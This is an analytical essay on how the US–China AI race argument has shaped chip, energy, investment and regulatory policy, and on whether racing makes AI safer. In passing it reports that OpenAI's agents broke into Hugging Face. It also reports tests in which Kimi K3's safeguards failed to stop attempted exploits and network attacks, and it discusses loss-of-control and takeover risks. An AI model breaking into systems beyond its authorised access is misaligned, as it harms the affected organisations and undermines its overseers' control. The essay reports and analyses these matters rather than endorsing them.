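Private investors have put far more money into AI than the Pentagon has. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Stanford University figures that put private investment in 2024 at $109 billion for American AI and $9.3 billion for Chinese AI. American developers therefore needed federal money less than they needed federal permits and help with electricity.

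AI companies asked for government help partly by warning that they might leave. In 2024 OpenAI showed the White House a plan for data centres that would each draw five gigawatts, about the output of five nuclear reactors, and could cost $100 billion. AI Now reports that the company threatened to move its business elsewhere without enough government support. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that an energy shortage could force American developers to relocate overseas, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. A shortage could push data centres abroad, but Anthropic would decide whether to accept an authoritarian government's offer, and given its views on such governments it would presumably refuse.

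In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for large AI data centres if the developers brought enough clean power and met security standards. President Trump revoked that order in July, the same day he published the AI Action Plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race".

The plan gave companies much of what they had requested in March and at the May hearing. It called for quicker environmental reviews of data centres, more federal land for them, a stronger grid, and a halt to the early closure of power stations. It also proposed looking into a nationwide version of the wetlands permit that Brad Smith had complained about. An accompanying order offered faster federal permits for projects that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts. A day later the Energy Department chose four of its sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South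 Carolina.

None of this required much public money, but the administration has since requested $20.2 billion in the Pentagon's 2027 budget to lend to manufacturers of critical technology, up from $1.5 billion. Almost all of it was in the same doubtful $350 billion package as the drone funding.

Biden and Trump both wanted to build data centres quickly to stay ahead of China, but they disagreed about what to ask of the companies. The race argument can't settle that disagreement. Requiring clean power might delay a project, which matters more if a few months could decide the race. But a federal permit does not commit a company to use its data centre for anything that matters to the race, and the company could use it to run video recommendations instead.

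AI Now also warns that the government could come to treat AI companies as "not just too big, but too strategically important, to fail". If investment in data centres collapsed, the companies could use the race argument to ask for a rescue, and officials who had repeated that argument for years would find it hard to refuse.

### American money in Chinese AI

President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese technology on 9 August 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They forbid some investments in Chinese chip, quantum computing and AI companies and require investors to report others. In its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the Treasury says it received about 100 reports in 21 months.

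Congress wrote the outbound investment programme into law on 18 December 2025 in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, attached to the annual defence bill. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) credits the House Select Committee on China with getting the law started. AI companies had not made limits on outbound investment a main request at the May 2025 hearing.

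On 22 October 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, proposed much stricter rules to carry out the law. The public could comment until 7 December, and the Treasury must issue a final version by 13 March 2027. Until then the 2025 rules remain in force.

| | Rules since January 2025 | Rules proposed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI developers | Ban depends on what the system is for or how much compute trained it | Ban covers developers of any AI system |
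| Robots, drones and self-driving vehicles | Unclear | Count as AI systems if they run on a model |
| Chinese start-ups that move abroad | May escape the rules | Covered if their main business is in China or a Chinese person can direct their management |
| American executives at foreign companies | Must stay out of banned deals | Must also report certain permitted deals that they direct |

The current ban generally applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Rhodium says the Treasury gave up on such thresholds because AI was changing too fast for one number to separate advanced models from ordinary ones. The provision on start-ups that move abroad seems to be a response to Manus, a Chinese AI company that moved to Singapore. The Treasury had struggled to justify its review of an American fund's investment in the company.

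According to Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, the proposal would apply only above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. The exception for stock makes some sense because someone who buys shares on an exchange usually pays another shareholder, so the company receives no new money. A venture capital fund gives a start-up money directly and often adds advice and contacts. Officials have worried about that advice and those contacts since 2023.

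Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". That effect is harder to show for AI than for many industries. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that his problem was chips and never money. But his company grew out of a hedge fund, and other Chinese start-ups may need investors more. The Treasury's case is strongest for young companies that gain expertise along with the money.

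The new ban is inconsistent with Trump's policy on chips. Under the proposal, an American could not invest $60,000 in a Chinese start-up that makes AI for dentists, but Nvidia could still apply to sell H200 chips to Alibaba, a sale that would help Chinese AI far more. European investors could also take the American's place, and Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules.

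### The race argument against regulation

Technology companies were using the race argument against domestic laws well before ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. AI Now found that the industry later used the same argument against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. Congress passed none of these, though the companies also made many other arguments and had many lobbyists.

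On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety, which had made developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. A week later, David Sacks said DeepSeek's R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But reporting test results would have slowed a developer very little, and China has had binding rules for public AI services since 2023.

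#### California's safety bill

SB 1047 was a California bill aimed at AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over serious harm. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI also opposed it and said Washington should set the rules. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

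The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, when a small one used in a risky setting could be just as dangerous. He also worried about holding back innovation, so the opponents' campaign may have influenced him. But he did not mention China, and there is little sign that the campaign's warning about it affected his decision.

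The campaign against SB 1047 led to a milder law, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing the first bill. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns, but it does not require outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the law.

#### The campaign to override state laws

In March 2025, Google joined OpenAI in asking for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced AI models. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said that uncoordinated state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

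On 22 May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters warned that America could otherwise lose the AI race to China. Ted Cruz championed the moratorium in the Senate, which removed it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had negotiated a compromise with Cruz, abandoned the deal because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. Most of the senators who voted with her agreed that America was in a race with China but did not think that winning it required giving up their states' laws.

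Supporters tried to put the moratorium in that year's defence bill and failed again. On 11 December Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Under the order, states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome could also lose some federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends largely on judges and on how much a state needs the money. Senators were still discussing a federal framework in September 2026, with OpenAI's encouragement.

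#### Political committees and the postponed order

In August 2025 Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI development and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two committees of its own for state politics.

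In February 2026 Anthropic countered this spending by giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic is at least as worried about China as Brockman is, so voters heard from two groups of companies that both wanted America to win but disagreed about regulation.

The race argument has also influenced White House policy. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on AI safety because he did not want it to get in the way of America's lead over China. In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the heads of several laboratories called for limits, he still backed a voluntary accord rather than binding rules.

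### The request for cheaper American models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, urged Trump to help American developers of open-weight models compete with China. They asked him to give these developers access to federal computing resources and to tell agencies to use their products. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report, says they warned that Beijing was using AI to make foreign companies dependent on Chinese technology.

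They had some evidence. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. Many American companies choose Chinese models because they cost less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's and perform nearly as well. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch models for a lower price, so their choices may exaggerate the trend, but those choices also show how easily customers can leave an American supplier.

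This request is about the diffusion race, and it would increase regulation. The administration was also considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would add to their paperwork. Officials evidently find the objection that paperwork helps China less persuasive when the rule concerns Chinese technology.

Federal computing time would lower a developer's costs, but the main beneficiaries might include Meta and Nvidia, which make open-weight models and hardly need the help. A smaller open-weight developer such as Thinking Machines has a better claim to that help.

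### "Mutually assured deregulation"

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the race argument leads rival governments to strip away safeguards and leaves both less secure. He calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice": win the race first and deal with safety afterwards. For it to make sense, he says, three things must be true:

1. A burst of speed has to produce a lasting lead.
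2. Safety rules have to slow companies down enough to matter.
3. Getting ahead has to bring more security than the missing safeguards take away.

Abiri thinks all three are false. On one popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. If a rival can catch up in months, a government that drops its safeguards gains a brief advantage but creates a lasting danger. He expects the danger to begin with cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda, then to include biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody controls. Most of these would threaten both countries, whichever one built the model.

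A simple game shows how two governments could end up there. Suppose that a country which drops its safeguards gains 3 points from moving faster, and that its rival loses 3. Suppose also that each country that drops them adds 2 points of danger for both. America's result comes first in each cell:

| | China keeps safeguards | China drops them |
|---|---:|---:|
| America keeps safeguards | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
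| America drops them | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

America and China each score one point more by dropping their safeguards, whatever the other does. So both drop them and score −4, when both could have scored 0 by keeping them.

The result holds only if the advantage of speed is larger than the added danger. If speed were worth only 1 point, America would score −1 by dropping its safeguards alone, and it would do better to keep them even if China dropped its own. Abiri argues that the advantage is small. If he is right, governments are mistaken rather than trapped, and America could correct its mistake without waiting for China to agree.

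The evidence of deregulation is stronger for America than for China. America has revoked an order, postponed another and tried to block state laws. In 2023 China dropped a plan to license every public AI service in advance, and Reuters reported at the time that Beijing wanted to support the industry. But China kept its security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri acknowledges that China's easing has been narrower, and that outsiders have to infer Beijing's reasons from its public statements.

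There is also a little direct evidence that American rhetoric affects the debate in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant pointed to its first line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but the effect is plausible, since American officials also cite Chinese ambitions when they argue against rules at home.

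### How much rules slow companies down

The best reply to Abiri is that some rules are expensive and slow, and a company answering to fifty states may face many of them. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the privacy law that the European Union began to enforce in 2018. Economists who studied Google's app store found that about a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, but the law clearly had a large effect on small developers.

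In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated that conflicting privacy laws in fifty states could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. The foundation assumed that every state would pass its own law, which has not happened.

Abiri himself cites the Dodd-Frank Act, America's main banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, as an example of harmful regulation. The act raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of mortgages and credit.

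He answers that well-designed rules can speed companies up. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision, which cut approval times by 40 percent. America's drug regulator reduced its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and set deadlines. These examples show that a regulator can become faster, but not that a company moves faster with a review than without one, which is the comparison that matters to someone opposing a new rule. The companies in the British sandbox had also applied to join it, so they may have been better prepared than most.

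In the race with China, regulatory delay matters more than compliance costs, because the largest developers can afford lawyers. The most relevant example is from China itself, where Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months in 2023 while officials assessed its security. America's lead may be no longer than that, so a similar review could erase it. But the delays did not last. Eleven companies had approval within a month of the Chinese rules taking effect, and officials had registered 346 AI services by March 2025. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models won approval within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

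The state laws that American developers complain about require much less than that. California's SB 53 does not require approval before a model is released, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. California generally gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives it 72 hours, so a company can satisfy both by meeting New York's deadline. This is an inconvenience for OpenAI, but it will not delay the company by a month.

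Other state laws could be more burdensome, especially those on the use of AI in hiring, lending or health care. A small company that sells hiring software across the country might reasonably want one national standard, because without it the company could spend a good part of its budget on lawyers. But it isn't competing with DeepSeek to build the most capable model, so the costs of conflicting laws fall most heavily on businesses that have little to do with the frontier race.

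## Does the race argument hold up?

Companies have used the race argument to ask for chip controls, chip sales, power stations and lighter regulation. A witness who wants Congress to help America reach the most powerful AI first usually needs four claims to be true:

1. China is pursuing the same goal.
2. Whoever gets there first gains a lasting advantage.
3. AI will be safer if America leads.
4. The proposed policy would lengthen America's lead.

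Someone who cares only about the diffusion race doesn't need all of these, because customers are worth having even if nobody ever builds AGI. But executives and senators often invoke the urgency of the frontier race when they are discussing market share.

### What China wants from AI

American lobbyists' claim that China wants to lead in AI has a basis in Chinese policy. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It is less clear what Beijing wants the technology for, and its recent policies mostly promote its widespread use.

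The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is the best example. It aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, in areas from factories to public services. It sets no date for building AGI. The Communist Party's proposals for the Five-Year Plan approved in March 2026, which runs to 2030, called for AI+ to go ahead in full and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) identifies signs in the plan that Beijing may be moving towards a real push for AGI, but does not treat the matter as settled.

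Chinese founders are more direct. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive now calls AGI the company's primary objective. Both men sound a lot like Sam Altman, and there is no obvious reason to believe him but not them.

Chinese AI companies have much less money than American ones. American private investment in AI was almost twelve times China's in 2024, though this excludes Chinese state funds. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, and later said it would spend more. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax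 and Zhipu AI combined.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, argues that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to beat America to superintelligence. The paper quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". It also points out that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

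Chinese laboratories often publish their models' weights, which supports the view that Beijing is not leading a race to superintelligence. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the balance of power would probably stop its companies from giving their best models to America. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently shown signs of preferring closed releases. If Beijing ordered every laboratory to keep its weights private, that would be much better evidence of a state-led race than anything in the AI+ Initiative.

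However, a government can change its position quickly. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could help attackers find and exploit software flaws, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). A security minister who believes that has a reason to want equally capable Chinese models. American planners also have to consider what China could do in 2028, and public documents from 2025 don't help much in predicting it.

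The evidence supports a narrower claim than Congress often hears. Some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and their government wants self-sufficiency and rapid adoption. That makes chip controls on those companies worth considering, but it doesn't show that Beijing is running the "AGI Manhattan Project" that Altman described to intelligence officials in 2017.

### How close China is

Researchers measure the gap between American and Chinese models in two ways. Some work out how many months ago an American laboratory released a model about as good as China's best one today. Others compare the current models' scores and report the difference as a percentage.

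Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, though the data end before the Chinese releases of summer 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4, released in preview in April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

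The gap looks smaller in some other measurements. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent Chinese open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI reports an average gap of four months since January 2026 for open-weight models from all countries.

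The contest looks even closer in percentage terms. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that the gap was 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. China Daily is state-run, but it describes the same trend.

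A small gap in test scores can hide a large difference in ability. Suppose a test has 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones, and two models answer all the easy ones. If one model also answers nine hard questions and the other answers three, they score 99 and 93. The gap is only six points, but the better model solved three times as many of the hard questions, which are the ones that matter at the frontier.

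Something like this happened with Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Gordon (2026) reported that Moonshot called it competitive with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model. Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot also acknowledged K3 was behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after the release.

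The first detailed results were much more mixed than that headline suggested. The Decoder reported that K3 ranked first in people's preferences for website code but did badly on very hard mathematics. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested its hacking skills and found them well below those of the best American models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Website code, rating from users' votes | 1,679 | 1,631 |
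| Hardest level of the FrontierMath problems | about 39% | close to 90% for some |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Software flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

A country that is behind in the AI race can still have a dangerous model. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if given initial access.

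The gap also depends on the date, shrinking when a Chinese company releases a model and growing when an American one does. K3 ranked third in July on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, but ABC News reported in mid-September that new American models had pushed it down to ninth. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

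Most of this evidence is consistent with a gap of roughly four to nine months, though the gap could be longer for the hardest tasks. These comparisons cover only released models, so they miss anything a laboratory keeps private.

### Would the first country keep its advantage?

Amadori and colleagues call the belief in a decisive strategic advantage the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, AI will eventually do most AI research. The leader's models will then improve faster than anyone else's, and the leader will use them to invent weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's forces or missile defences that neutralise its nuclear weapons. The leader could then force every other AI project to stop.

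People who believe the race argument care so much about a few months because a small lead could become enormous once AI takes over AI research. Suppose that AI capability doubles every year and America is six months ahead, so its capability is about 1.4 times China's. American AI then becomes good enough to take over AI research, and American capability starts doubling every month. By the time China reaches the same point six months later, America's capability has doubled six times and is 64 times China's.

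If China copied enough from the American models to reach the turning point only two months after America, America would be four times ahead instead of 64. In this example, the lead in months doesn't widen once both countries are growing at the new speed, so the leader has to do something decisive in the time it has.

Over the past few years, developers have copied several major AI advances quickly. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

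Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is one reason followers can catch up so cheaply. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters, compared with the 37 billion that R1 uses at a time. The small model scored 92.8 percent on a standard mathematics test, against R1's 97.3, but only 49.1 percent on difficult science questions, against 71.5. Apparently, a follower can copy a narrow skill very well for little money, but broad knowledge is harder to transfer. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for having several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

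American officials think Moonshot did this on a large scale. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused it of distilling Anthropic's models. If he is right, K3 is partly evidence of American strength, but also evidence that the strength is hard to keep. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. On AISI's figures, anyone with enough hardware can soon run a model with roughly the cyber skills of the best models American companies were selling four to seven months earlier.

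An old forecast by Anthropic is another way to check the race argument. In a pitch to investors, reported in 2023 and quoted by Amadori and colleagues, the company predicted that those training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". So far, no company seems to have pulled that far ahead. Anthropic could answer that the next few years will be the decisive ones.

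A leader could also stop selling its best model but keep using it for its own research. Chinese laboratories could not then distil it. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos shows that a company is willing to do something like this for a while. But developers need customers to pay for their data centres, so keeping the best model private for years would be very expensive unless a government paid. Spies might also steal the weights.

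Even a huge lead in software would not automatically become a military lead, because a country would still have to manufacture and test drones and missile interceptors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that a nuclear power could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can test that claim today, but a country needs only a few surviving nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

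Past experience gives little reason to expect a lead in AI to last. But it is a weaker guide to what happens once AI does most AI research, and Amodei said in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. A government could reasonably guard against a decisive lead without assuming one is likely.

### Would an American lead make AI safer?

The first evidence for the race argument is how the laboratories behave. AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write software exploits or carry out attacks. American developers put safeguards on the public versions of their models, and the testers had to switch these off to measure what the models could do. People outside government can also criticise and sue American companies, which is much harder in China.

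Still, America's lead did not prevent OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face or stop the release of K3. A lead can make AI safer only if the leader uses it to be more careful.

#### A model of two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how careful teams would be when competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

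A team gets 1 point if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If its rival builds a safe AI, it gets *1 − e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e = 0* doesn't mind which team builds a safe AI, while a team with *e = 1* considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose the same *s*, each has a half chance of winning. One team then considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

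- Its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*.
- Winning is worth *s* on average, and losing is worth *s(1 − e)*, so winning is better by *se*. The cut therefore gains the team *εse/μ*.
- Half the time the team would have won anyway, and now its AI is less safe. That costs it *ε/2*.

The team keeps cutting as long as the gain is larger than the cost. It stops when *se/μ = 1/2*, which gives

*s = μ/(2e)*,

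or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Neither team can then do better by changing its safety level alone.

| Enmity, *e* | Safety if *μ* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster | Safety if *μ* = 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Safety falls as enmity rises, because each team becomes more willing to risk a disaster to stop the other from winning. Safety rises with *μ*, because skill then decides the race more often than cutting corners does. These percentages come from made-up inputs, so they are not forecasts.

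Adding competitors reduces safety in the model. When *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the formula becomes *s = μ/(en)*. At *μ* = 0.5 and full enmity, going from two teams to five cuts safety from 25 to 10 percent. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes three American frontier developers and a changing group of dozens in China. By this reasoning, the number of serious competitors may matter as much as their nationality.

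#### The argument for a comfortable lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to race. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because America could give up part of its lead to work longer on safety, and could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him. In another version of it, every team knows every other team's capability. If the leader has a capability lead of *Δ* and a safety level of *s*, the runner-up must lower its own safety to *s − Δ* to catch up. Winning would then be worth *s − Δ* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s(1 − e)*, where *e* is enmity. The leader can therefore be as safe as *s = Δ/e* before the runner-up gains by taking the extra risk. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of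 0.1 allows only 20 percent safety, while a lead of 0.3 allows 60 percent.

The lead that matters here is the one over the runner-up, whoever that is. When K3 came out, Anthropic and OpenAI had the two models ranked above it. Cutting off China's chips would not have put either company further ahead of the other. The cutoff would help if Anthropic feared a Chinese victory much more than an OpenAI victory, but in the race model every team has the same enmity towards every other.

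Another result is awkward for the companies that have asked Congress to measure AI progress. In the model, with two teams, *μ* at 0.5 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 75 percent if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and about 83 percent if both teams know both, because teams that learn they are close take more risks. In real life, though, governments would also need such measurements to check that a rival was keeping an agreement.

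#### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. The teams either have complete information or lack some of it entirely, and they choose their safety levels simultaneously instead of reacting to one another over years. The teams also can't invest in becoming more capable, so the model leaves out export controls and new data centres.

The race model has other gaps that matter for policy. It assumes one winner and one moment of danger, whereas real developers release many AI systems and can learn from small accidents. It treats safety only as something that slows a team down, but customers and governments may prefer a reliable system. It also leaves out any regulator that could set a minimum safety level for everyone, although it gives a good reason to have one, since a binding minimum would stop each team from gaining by going below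 it.

The model also assumes that coming first matters enormously. If the loser can copy the winner's work within months, losing is less terrible and *e* should be lower. The two middle claims of the race argument are therefore in tension. The more people believe that the first country will dominate the rest permanently, the more risks they will accept to be that country, and the less likely they are to use a lead for caution.

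#### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies directly to Aschenbrenner and gives three reasons not to race. The first is that America could lose, since at most one country can win. Provoking a race would be especially unwise if China then overtook America. Supporters of racing could answer that China may overtake America anyway if America relaxes, but that depends on how hard China would try if America hadn't provoked it.

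The second danger is war. Satellites can count missiles, but AI capability is hard to measure, as the estimates of 3 percent and eight months show. Two governments could each believe they were ahead and would win a confrontation. Racing could also lead them to automate more military decisions, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. If one country seemed close to a decisive advantage, the other might attack to prevent it.

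Rendall and colleagues are fairly cautious about that last possibility. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither America nor China would lightly attack a nuclear power over what looked like a research project. But America did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an AI visibly improving itself might frighten a government just as much.

They consider loss of control potentially the worst danger. A race takes time and researchers away from safety work, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI appearing by 2043. Power-seeking AI wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic, so the figure is better evidence of widespread concern than of the probability of disaster.

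They think Aschenbrenner's plan depends on too many things going right. America would have to reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and then persuade or force Beijing to accept its rules without losing too much in the process. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator take power in America. And the government would have to want to use its lead to make AI safer, and they see little sign of that under President Trump.

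The last objection is the most practical. OpenAI paused part of its frontier work after the Hugging Face incident, so a leader can slow down. But a lead improves safety only if somebody decides in advance how much of it to give up and how to use the time. None of the executives at the May 2025 hearing proposed such a commitment.

These dangers also don't count equally against every policy. Limiting chip sales to China doesn't require any American company to test its models less, though it may increase tension over Taiwan. Removing safety rules to move faster is much closer to what Armstrong and colleagues describe. Sharing safety research can help even during a rivalry. Rendall and colleagues point out that America told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to launch one by accident.

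### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is risky even if nobody is racing, because it makes careful public discussion seem like a luxury and turns possible partners into enemies. They warned that if the talk leads to a real race, developers might cut corners on safety and governments might come into conflict. If one group wins, it could gain too much power. They suggested that leaders instead present AI as a shared priority for the good of the world.

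Race talk raises *e* in the model. When Tim Scott tells a chief executive that losing "is not an option", he is describing a rival's success as close to a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Schmidt and Wang had both testified to Congress about the need to stay ahead of China.

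The claim that China is racing could become true because American officials act on it. If they restrict China's chips and speed up American developers, Chinese officials may decide that they have to race, which would give the Americans the evidence they lacked at the start.

Something similar happened with missiles. John F. Kennedy warned during the 1960 election campaign that the Soviet Union was ahead, but satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful of long-range missiles. America deployed about a thousand new ones anyway, and the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its own arsenal later in the decade. It had other reasons, including its humiliation in the Cuban Missile Crisis, so the American warnings were at most part of the cause.

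The evidence for AI is weaker. It includes a Chinese conference participant's complaint to Samm Sacks about Trump's AI Action Plan, and the change of tone that Epoch AI detects in the Five-Year Plan would also fit. But Beijing announced its 2030 goal in 2017, before most American companies had made the race argument to Congress. It also has ordinary reasons to want good AI, such as economic growth and a shrinking workforce. Export controls have probably influenced Chinese leaders far more than speeches have.

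Race talk probably strengthens a rivalry that would have existed without it. Race talk still calls for care, because the two governments have only just agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

### Do the policies lengthen the lead?

Compute is the best place to look for an effect, because Epoch AI considers it the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. In April 2026 it thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making more chips in China. It also quoted Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, which makes some of China's best models, as saying "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening."

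The measured gap between American and Chinese AI has not clearly grown since America introduced export controls in October 2022. Epoch AI's average of seven months covers most of the period since then, and several measures from 2026 are lower. The controls may still have helped, since Chinese developers might otherwise have caught up completely, but a witness can't cite America's lead alone as proof that the controls work.

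To estimate roughly what the controls might achieve, suppose that effective compute, which accounts for both more chips and better algorithms, grows tenfold a year at the frontier. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is then 12 months behind, and each halving of its compute puts it another 3.6 months behind.

| Situation of Chinese developers in this example | Months behind |
|---|---:|
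| A tenth of American compute, no copying | 12 |
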